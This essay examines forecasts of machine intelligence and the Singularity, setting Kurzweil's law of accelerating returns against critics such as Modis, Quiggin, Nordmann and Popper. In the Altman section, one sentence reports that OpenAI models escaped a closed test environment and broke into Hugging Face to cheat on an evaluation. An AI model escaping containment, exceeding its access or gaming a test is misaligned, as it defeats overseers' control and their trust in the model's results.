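# Predictions of Machine Intelligence and the Singularity, and the Critiques from Body, Emotion and History

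## What is being predicted: machine intelligence and the Singularity

Machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do tasks that need thought when people do them, such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract. Since the 1950s, AI researchers and futurists have tried to predict when machines will match the human mind. Many of them expect a much larger upheaval to follow, which they call the Singularity. Some critics reply that a mind needs a living body, with feelings and a past. Others reply that the forecasters have misread the history of technology. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same words for several different events.

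### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, though definitions differ on how wide. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses a very demanding standard. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast for 2029 of an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as nursing a patient and fixing a roof, so a machine that equalled people at all the work they do on a computer could still fall short.

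Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It might only think faster than people, or it might think in ways they cannot. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and thought it profoundly different from strong superhumanity. Vinge suggested that even if a dog's mind ran very fast, a thousand years of dog life might not add up to one human insight.

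A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, given as a single date or as probabilities over a range of dates. The milestone matters as much as the date, because two people who both say "by 2035" are making different forecasts if one means AGI and the other means superintelligence.

Most of the current argument is about large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to make them useful. A model stores what it learns in billions of numbers called parameters. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that these numbers stay fixed once training ends, so a model does not learn from the work it does afterwards. An AI agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, giving it the goal again at every turn, so that it can work through a long task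 step by step.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam remembered a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased this private conversation in a single sentence, which gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed that machines were missing, and took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds. In this sense the Singularity is an acceleration of technology in general that never levels off.

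Many people use the word "singularity" more loosely than mathematicians do. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) contrasts two curves. The function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity at t = 1. It equals 10 when t is 0.9, 100 when t is 0.99 and 1,000 when t is 0.999, and it has no value at t = 1. The function 2^t, which doubles with every unit of time, also grows fast, but its value and slope are finite at every date. Many forecasters argue only for steady doubling, which never produces a singularity. Walsh adds that the shape of the curve depends on the measuring scale. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a multiplication, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. A forecast of a break in history therefore needs a justification other than the shape of the curve.

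In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

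Good's explosion is a much narrower idea than Ulam's acceleration. It requires only a machine that is good enough at designing other machines, not a trend in transport, medicine or energy. Good left open how large each improvement would be, which matters because a series of ever smaller improvements might not lead to an explosion.

Good also asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge made this limit on prediction central to his idea of the Singularity. He had used the word "singularity" in print in 1983, and in his 1993 paper, written for a NASA symposium, he described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such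 simulations at far higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers like himself had felt the effect early, because those who extrapolated carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge gave a date range for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI enthusiasts had been making the same kind of claim for thirty years. A promise of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely, so Vinge gave fixed dates that could turn out wrong. At the end of 2026, the period he gave has not yet ended.

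Vinge saw AI as only one of several routes to the Singularity. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these routes. Writers who expect superhuman machines tend to describe a danger, while those who expect enhanced humans tend to describe an escape from disease and ageing. Kurzweil's Singularity, which he dates to 2045, is a merger of people with their machines, so an argument against free-standing artificial minds may not apply to it.

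### How the meanings come apart

Vinge expected three things to occur together: accelerating technological progress, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which the future cannot be predicted. Eden concludes that all careful accounts of the Singularity similarly combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But these developments need not occur together.

Human researchers with better tools and more money could keep speeding up technology for decades without ever building a superhuman mind. Vinge considered that outcome and declined to call it the Singularity, describing it instead as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

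Suppose AI systems design better AI systems every few months, and the latest ones are superb at mathematics, but drug trials still take years and power stations still take a decade to build. Good's explosion would be under way, but most people's lives would change little for some time. Or suppose one laboratory builds a single superhuman system that cannot improve its own design. People might still be unable to foresee what it will do, in which case Vinge's horizon would have arrived without an explosion.

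Some authors do hold these mixed positions. Walsh predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but called runaway growth improbable in the same article. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. He considers the step to superintelligence no more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

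Two of the meanings of "Singularity" conflict. Vinge's point was that our models would stop working beyond the Singularity. Kurzweil, however, says that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, and he needs a working model to put a number on that change.

### A hard case: Altman in July and December

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made two statements in 2026 that appear to contradict each other. In July, he said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On 6 December, he said on *The a16z Show* that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). If both describe the same event, they cannot both be right, because something that had begun by July could not still be about to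 begin in December.

Altman did not define the singularity in his July remark, so reporters supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) opens with the claim that AI has reached a threshold at which it can improve itself, which is Good's meaning. The article's quotes from Altman do not mention self-improvement. He spoke of reaching the moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss, not very seriously, over lunch.

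His earlier essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is a better guide. In it he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The blogger thezvi discusses the essay at length in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. No light returns from behind a black hole's event horizon, so the image is Vinge's. But the essay's thesis was closer to Ulam's, that change would come gradually as one new capability after another became routine. Read that way, the July remark is a claim about acceleration. Quiroz-Gutierrez sees the difficulty with this claim. If the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, each new thing AI can do may count as a further sign that it has arrived, and it becomes hard to say what would count against the claim.

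In December Altman was more specific. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as having no great confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the industry's name for Good's loop, and Altman was treating it as still to come. He also wanted a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He hopes, in other words, to keep Vinge's horizon at a distance by agreement. Yet in the longer Chinese version of the same conversation, published by 凤凰网 as *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he speaks as though the singularity has already begun, remarking that the oddest part of living through it so far is its effect on one's sense of time.

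Altman's remarks are therefore consistent if he means that acceleration has begun but the explosion and the horizon are still to come. This reading is generous, because he never draws these distinctions himself.

His critics in July were also choosing what "singularity" meant. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that nothing of the kind had happened. These criteria test for independence, which Good's argument does not require, since he expressly allowed for a docile machine.

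Riemer and Peter respond to Good's loop by arguing that a model cannot alter its own parameters while it runs, and that making a smarter one takes new data, tens of thousands of chips and another training run that people start. They are right that people still start the loop, but the fixed parameters are a weaker point, because Good's machines design their successors rather than rewriting themselves. The loop depends on how much of the work of building the next model the present one can do. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that laboratories and investors were organising around the possibility that this loop is starting to close, and that one company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. This funding reflects what investors expect and does not show that the loop runs unaided.

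### Two families of critique

Riemer and Peter's deeper objection is that human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs. People learn by acting and sensing, and their goals come from having to eat, sleep and belong. An AI model, they say, has "no stake in anything". Other critics in this long tradition emphasize emotion, or the evolution, upbringing and culture that form a human mind over time. They all believe that forecasters have mistaken one part of the mind, the part that solves stated problems, for the whole. On this view, intelligence is not a single scale along which machines are approaching humans.

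The other family of critiques draws on history rather than the nature of minds. Technologies often improve quickly and then level off, and confident forecasts of thinking machines have failed before. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, recalls that futurists in his childhood promised domed cities, underwater cities and jet-pack commuting, which never arrived. Vinge also considered that the Singularity might not happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s, and computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up".

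An objection from either family may be that the predicted date is wrong, that the event will never happen, or that the resulting machine would not be a mind. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Good's missed deadline discredits his timing but does not show that nobody will ever build the machine. To show that, a critic has to find an obstacle that more time and money will not remove. The critic also has to say which event it blocks, since a person can doubt one and expect another, as Walsh does when he doubts runaway growth but expects superhuman AI.

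"It would not be a mind" is a different claim, about what the machine is rather than what it can do. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge listed this argument among the reasons the Singularity might never come, but it does not obviously belong there. A machine that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, might still produce better proofs, plans and chip designs than any person, and that would be enough to set off Good's intelligence explosion.

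The critique from the body counts against forecasts of machine performance only if lacking a body makes machines worse at tasks. Riemer and Peter suggest that it does, since AI remains hopeless at some tasks that any child can do, but they also grant that it outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. According to the Chinese account, their unreleased models made the discoveries. Those models had no body and no needs, so if that lack limits machines, the limit is more likely to appear in physical skill or felt experience than in abstract problem-solving.

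## The argument from accelerating technology

Kurzweil bases his two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, whatever happens to any single technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls this argument the most ambitious and influential attempt to show that technology will inevitably transform humanity.

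Kurzweil has kept his 2029 and 2045 forecasts. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the first to 1999. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that he still stands by both, though it mentions a millionfold gain in intelligence rather than a billionfold one. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him in November as expecting that human thinking, extended by machines, "will expand exponentially", but gives no date.

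### The law, premise by premise

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage uses the better methods produced by the stage before. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he places both on one accelerating curve. The first steps of life took billions of years, the first tools took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took less than a decade.

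Success also attracts money. As computing becomes cheaper, people invest more in improving it, and Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Growth usually stops when some resource runs short, however. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space become scarce, and then their numbers level off, producing an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that every method, or "paradigm", follows such a curve, including the shrinking of transistors on a chip, but he argues that engineers switch to another method when one nears its limit. According to Fisher and Severini's summary of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, each successive S-curve is steeper than those before it, and together they produce exponential growth. Kurzweil does not expect the supply of matter and energy to limit this growth in this century.

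Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

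He then generalises from computing to all technology. He writes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. Doubling every decade gives only about 14,800 years, and the larger figure requires the doubling to speed up. A more serious problem is that "progress", unlike calculations per second per dollar, has no unit of measurement.

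The essay's own milestones are all about hardware. It predicts that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as one human brain around 2023, and as much as all human brains together around 2049. (A later section examines Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power.) Kurzweil says such hardware is necessary but not sufficient, because a machine also needs the right software, which he hoped to get by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. The website Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book sets out the resulting timetable: affordable brain-scale hardware around 2020, machines that pass for human in conversation around 2030, and then runaway growth in AI.

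The date of 2029 therefore combines a hardware forecast based on a century of data with a software forecast that has no comparable trend to support it. Kurzweil can fairly say that cheap computing made capable software possible, as he expected. But he had based his timetable on scans of brains, and the large language models of 2026 learned from text instead.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

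Three growth curves look alike at first but differ greatly later. Let x be the growing quantity, t the time, and r and k positive constants.

- **Exponential growth:** dx/dt = r·x, so x = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. Each doubling takes the same time.
- **Logistic growth:** dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M), so x = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). M is the ceiling and t₀ the date at which x reaches half of it. The factor (1 − x/M) is close to 1 at first and shrinks to 0 near the ceiling.
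- **Hyperbolic growth:** dx/dt = k·x², so x = 1/(k·(T − t)). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at the finite date T.

Of the three, only hyperbolic growth has a true singularity, as in Walsh's 1/(1 − t). A quantity growing this way that starts at 1 and doubles in the first year reaches 4 six months later, 8 three months after that, and infinity at the end of the second year.

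An exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year keeps growing, while a logistic curve that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000 levels off as it approaches that ceiling.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

At year 5 the two curves differ by about 3%, which a small measurement error could hide, but by year 15 the exponential curve is more than thirty times as high as the logistic one. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead, the logistic value at year 5 would be 31.9. A forecaster therefore can't tell from early data whether there is a ceiling, or how high it is.

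Kurzweil's essay includes a small model that produces exponential growth. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design computers. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. When he adds spending that also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil makes an algebra error, so his final formula reduces to an exponential of t², which rises more slowly, but solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.

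The result depends on the assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic even without extra spending. If it rose only with the square root, because each discovery helped less than the last, knowledge would eventually grow roughly as t², taking longer to double each time. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because he holds that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. That argument does not account for the possibility that innovations become harder to find.

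Even a double exponential is finite at every date, and Kurzweil agrees that on his account "the growth rates remain finite". The year 2045 is therefore his judgement of when growth will be fast enough to transform human life, not a special point on the curve.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if one takes his shrinking intervals of twenty, fourteen and seven years literally. If every interval after the fourteen years is half the last, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28 years, and infinitely many steps fit in before 2028. But exponential growth can produce similar intervals at first, so a few shrinking intervals do not show whether their total is finite. Suppose each step is twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000, and the pace doubles every decade. The steps then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and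 their total has no finite limit.

### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

Before Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams had also extrapolated from a doubling time to the end of history as people know it. In 1904 he proposed a "law of acceleration", based on his estimate that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He took this doubling as a guide to progress in general, and in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) he extended the law to thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

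Adams reached his dates by dividing history into phases and taking the length of each, in years, as the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams conceded that the mechanical phase might last a century longer, until 2000. The electric phase would then last √400, or 20 years, and the ethereal phase would end around 2025.

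The rule gives different results in different units of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a calculation in months makes the electric phase last five years rather than seventeen. Adams also got a final date only because he stopped after the ethereal phase. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so continuing the calculation in years would give endless further phases, with lengths approaching one year.

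Coal power did not keep doubling either. At Adams's rate, it would have grown about four-thousandfold between 1900 and 2020. Kurzweil could accept this, since he expects single technologies to level off. A harder problem for him is that Adams went from measurements of coal to claims about thought, which no one had measured, and Kurzweil goes from computing per dollar to intelligence in a similar way. Kurzweil's step is more reasonable because computers, unlike coal, do some of the work of thinking, but it still needs its own evidence.

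Adams's later date fell in the year Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", so someone who agrees with Altman could call Adams's forecast a success. But a correct date would not improve the arithmetic behind the forecast, and alone it would be weak support for the law that produced it.

### Modis on ceilings and milestones

A central graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses data that the physicist Theodore Modis collected. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it, following an S-curve. World population closely followed an S-curve in the twentieth century.

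Modis also tries to estimate how much growth remains when an exponential starts to look dramatic. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above it, and an observer can tell them apart. He concludes from his examples that growth begins to affect society seriously between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. That would leave at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a Singularity. For Moore's law, he expected less than an eightfold increase from the 2012 level.

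This calculation works only if the ceiling is already known. Modis could place the turning point for oil because he had decades of data from after it. For a trend that is still rising, his rule assumes that the present impact is roughly a tenth of the final level, which Kurzweil disputes.

According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that exponential trends will turn into S-curves, but only after the Singularity, when it no longer matters. As for the cascade of new technologies, Modis answers that a series of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, and Italy built its railways in three, and both series came to an end. Kurzweil takes ever faster replacement of one technology by the next as a sign of acceleration, but on Modis's model it can be a sign of exhaustion. A worker who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before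 may conclude that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis has shown that cascades can end, but not that computing's cascade is close to ending.

Modis's criticism of the milestone graph is stronger. The graph shows major events in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, coming closer together over time. Modis gathered 302 milestones from some fifteen lists and grouped them into 28. He admits that he supplied the dates for one list himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. People also remember recent events better than distant ones. When someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would know of it in a thousand years. He says this bias alone could produce the whole exponential pattern.

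Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, so the change each one introduces equals a constant divided by the gap that follows it. A list with many recent milestones will therefore show rapid recent change by definition.

Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the data. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. It can reach infinity because the growth is exponential per milestone rather than per year. The gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. The logistic fit put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

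The infinite change forecast for 2022 did not arrive. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis finds that none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared, and he regards this as confirmation of the logistic curve. He suggests that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count against the exponential fit to his data, but less clearly than he suggests, because he also judges what qualifies as a milestone. If the arrival of large language models counts, for example, there was one well before 2033.

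Modis has made the opposite mistake to the one he finds in Kurzweil. In 2005 he announced that the rapid spread of the internet was over. He wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and that the European Union would not rise much above 67%. He attributed the gap to culture, saying that European society accepts less change, owns fewer cars per person and never went to the moon. Internet use in the United States later rose to about 92%. Modis was right that growth had to level off, since it can't exceed 100% of the population, and he did allow for a new wave after about a decade, but he mistook a slowdown for the ceiling. Fitting an S-curve requires guessing the limit, and a bad guess can mislead a forecaster as badly as leaving the limit out.

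### What the curves measure

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, questions whether technology has accelerated. A philosopher of science born in 1956, he compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. He has mainly seen the rise of information technology, along with the birth-control pill and a moon landing that led to little.

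He thinks the belief in acceleration comes from charts of productivity since the dawn of humanity, which stay almost flat until about 1750 and then rise steeply. In his view, these charts show the growth of capitalism. New markets and a finer division of labour can raise output without any new technology, so economic growth is a poor measure of technical progress.

Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother has the same weakness as Modis's milestones, because another writer could choose a different list of inventions. The point about productivity does not affect Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000, which measures a technical capacity directly. Nordmann's objection weakens the claim that all technology is accelerating but leaves the claim about computing mostly intact.

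He also explains that the trend in computing has been so regular because the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. On this account, the trend may not continue once companies stop paying for it or reach a physical limit. The economist Arnold Kling reports a similar argument by the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who sees improvements in computing as a response to demand. Tuomi also finds that computing power has tended to double closer to every three years than every eighteen months. Over thirty years, doubling every three years multiplies computing power by about a thousand, instead of the million that doubling every eighteen months would give.

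Nordmann gives an example of forecasters applying such a curve elsewhere. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts projected that the interface would be as fast as speech by 2020. They overlooked the intense concentration each bit required from the user, which more computing power would not remove.

### Computing power today

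AI computing is still growing very fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November the group estimated that the capacity of all chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, largely because of newer chips, but it expects that pace to slow.

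The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers implies that by 2026 computing power per dollar should double every ten and a half months. Epoch's doubling time of nine months is shorter, but it is for total computing power, which also rises when buyers spend more. Since spending on AI chips (N in Kurzweil's model) has been rising quickly, computing power per dollar (V) must be doubling more slowly than every nine months. The figures support Kurzweil on exponential growth over a few years, but not on a growth rate that itself keeps rising, because the rate for chip sales has fallen since 2023.

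### Whether people will want that much computing

If part of the growth comes from spending, it can continue only while people want more computing. The Australian economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, centred his response to Kurzweil's book on this point. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) grants that computing power might grow a thousandfold in twenty years and describes two possible results. Computers might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade away. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, and each sector it took over would begin to grow at the speed of computing. This had already happened in communications, where Quiggin put technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and at 70% from about 1990.

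The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is ε and the price is p, total spending is proportional to p^(1 − ε). If the price of computing falls a thousandfold, spending on it rises about fourfold with an elasticity of 1.2 and falls to about a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

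He also suggested why demand might stay near that edge. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponential growth in hardware yields only linear progress. Intelligence might be a problem of this kind, which also weakens the inference from faster hardware to human-level AI.

In *Singularity draft review*, John Q (2005) observed that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Computing had advanced rapidly while transport had barely changed. Quiggin considered the Singularity science fiction, but he refused to rule out a period of extraordinary economic growth and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

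That growth has not happened so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds that the United States economy stayed on its usual trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The lack of faster growth is evidence against rapid social change up to 2024, but it does not show how well machines can think, because a computer can prove theorems even when the economy grows at 2% a year.

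In October 2026 Quiggin reissued his review because he thought it already contained the analysis people were now applying to AI. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept the same predicted dates as they approached.

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), a second reissue in November, applies the 2005 question to the companies building data centres. Here the commodity is AI output, which is rapidly becoming cheaper, and the question is whether sales will grow fast enough to repay the investment. If superintelligent agents arrive, Quiggin writes, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave most others largely as they are, and investors will lose most of their money. He finds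 the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but says that nobody can be sure. That outcome would also remove rising spending, one of the two sources of growth in Kurzweil's model. If spending stopped rising, the double exponential would become an ordinary one, and if it fell, computing would grow more slowly still.

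## Whether history makes the Singularity inevitable

Kurzweil's model works only if engineers find a new computing method whenever an old one reaches its limits, and if investors keep paying for it. He treats this as more than likely and, according to Fisher and Severini, calls the Singularity our "destiny". A chart of past computers can justify that word only if one also believes that history follows a fixed course. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could refute any such belief by logic alone.

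### Popper's argument

Popper used the word historicism for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its future. He had politics in mind. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, quotes the dedication of Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". The refutation has five steps:

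1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. Popper also argued, more formally, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance.

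The third step does not fully follow from the first two, because some parts of history may depend very little on new discoveries. Marcuse found the argument inconclusive because historical conditions also shape the growth of knowledge, so someone who understood those conditions might foresee some of that growth. Popper himself accepted predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow", and objected only to unconditional prophecy. An article on Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx was not prophesying, because he described tendencies that other events could stop. AI forecasters can use the same defence if they stop calling the Singularity "inevitable".

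Popper's second argument was that scientists test a law on many cases, but human history has happened only once. In a comparison quoted on the website Farnam Street, he says that watching a single caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not teach us that it is going to turn into a butterfly. Kurzweil's curve from the first cells to the computer also describes a single case.

In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, the blogger Perone applies Popper's critique of historicism to the Singularity. Perone doesn't object to futurists offering their forecasts as personal views, only to their presenting them as science.

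### Predicting the rate but not the content

A forecaster can reply that we often know how fast something will change without knowing how it will change. Insurers predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Kurzweil similarly uses his law to predict how fast computing will improve without specifying the next method. His record lends this reply some support. In 2005 he expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips by about now. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that they have not, yet computing power has kept growing quickly on silicon.

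But a rate can depend on new discoveries, which may not come. The same book traces the top speed of human travel from horses, at about 35 miles an hour, through steam trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets to the 24,816 miles an hour that the crew of Apollo 10 reached in May 1969. Each method took over from the last, as Kurzweil's paradigms do. A forecaster who extended the curve in 1969 would have been badly wrong, because nobody found an easier way to go faster, and the record still stood more than fifty years later. Unlike the insurer's forecast for next year, a prediction that such a rate will continue assumes that someone will find the next method. This makes it a prediction about future knowledge, which Popper ruled out.

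Vinge went further than Kurzweil. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that what followed would be as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Fisher and Severini add that he thought the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". He therefore agreed with Popper that future discoveries are unpredictable, but still thought the outcome was certain.

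The number of possible routes might justify this confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four in Vinge's 1993 paper has a 30% chance of success. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But Vinge says that all of them except the biological improvement of the brain depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Having several routes makes success more likely, but not certain. Vinge later took the alternative seriously enough to give a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

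### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about AI's long-term effects are mostly disagreeing about history and philosophy. They divide these people into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable. Fisher and Severini count Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman among them; Altman has called the future "unstoppable". They also include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who avoids Kurzweil's talk of cosmic purpose but, in their view, treats technology as a force with its own fate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist, who thinks radical change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

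Weak skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to predict the distant future but dispute the curves. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, reject long-range prediction or deny that a machine could be intelligent at all. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

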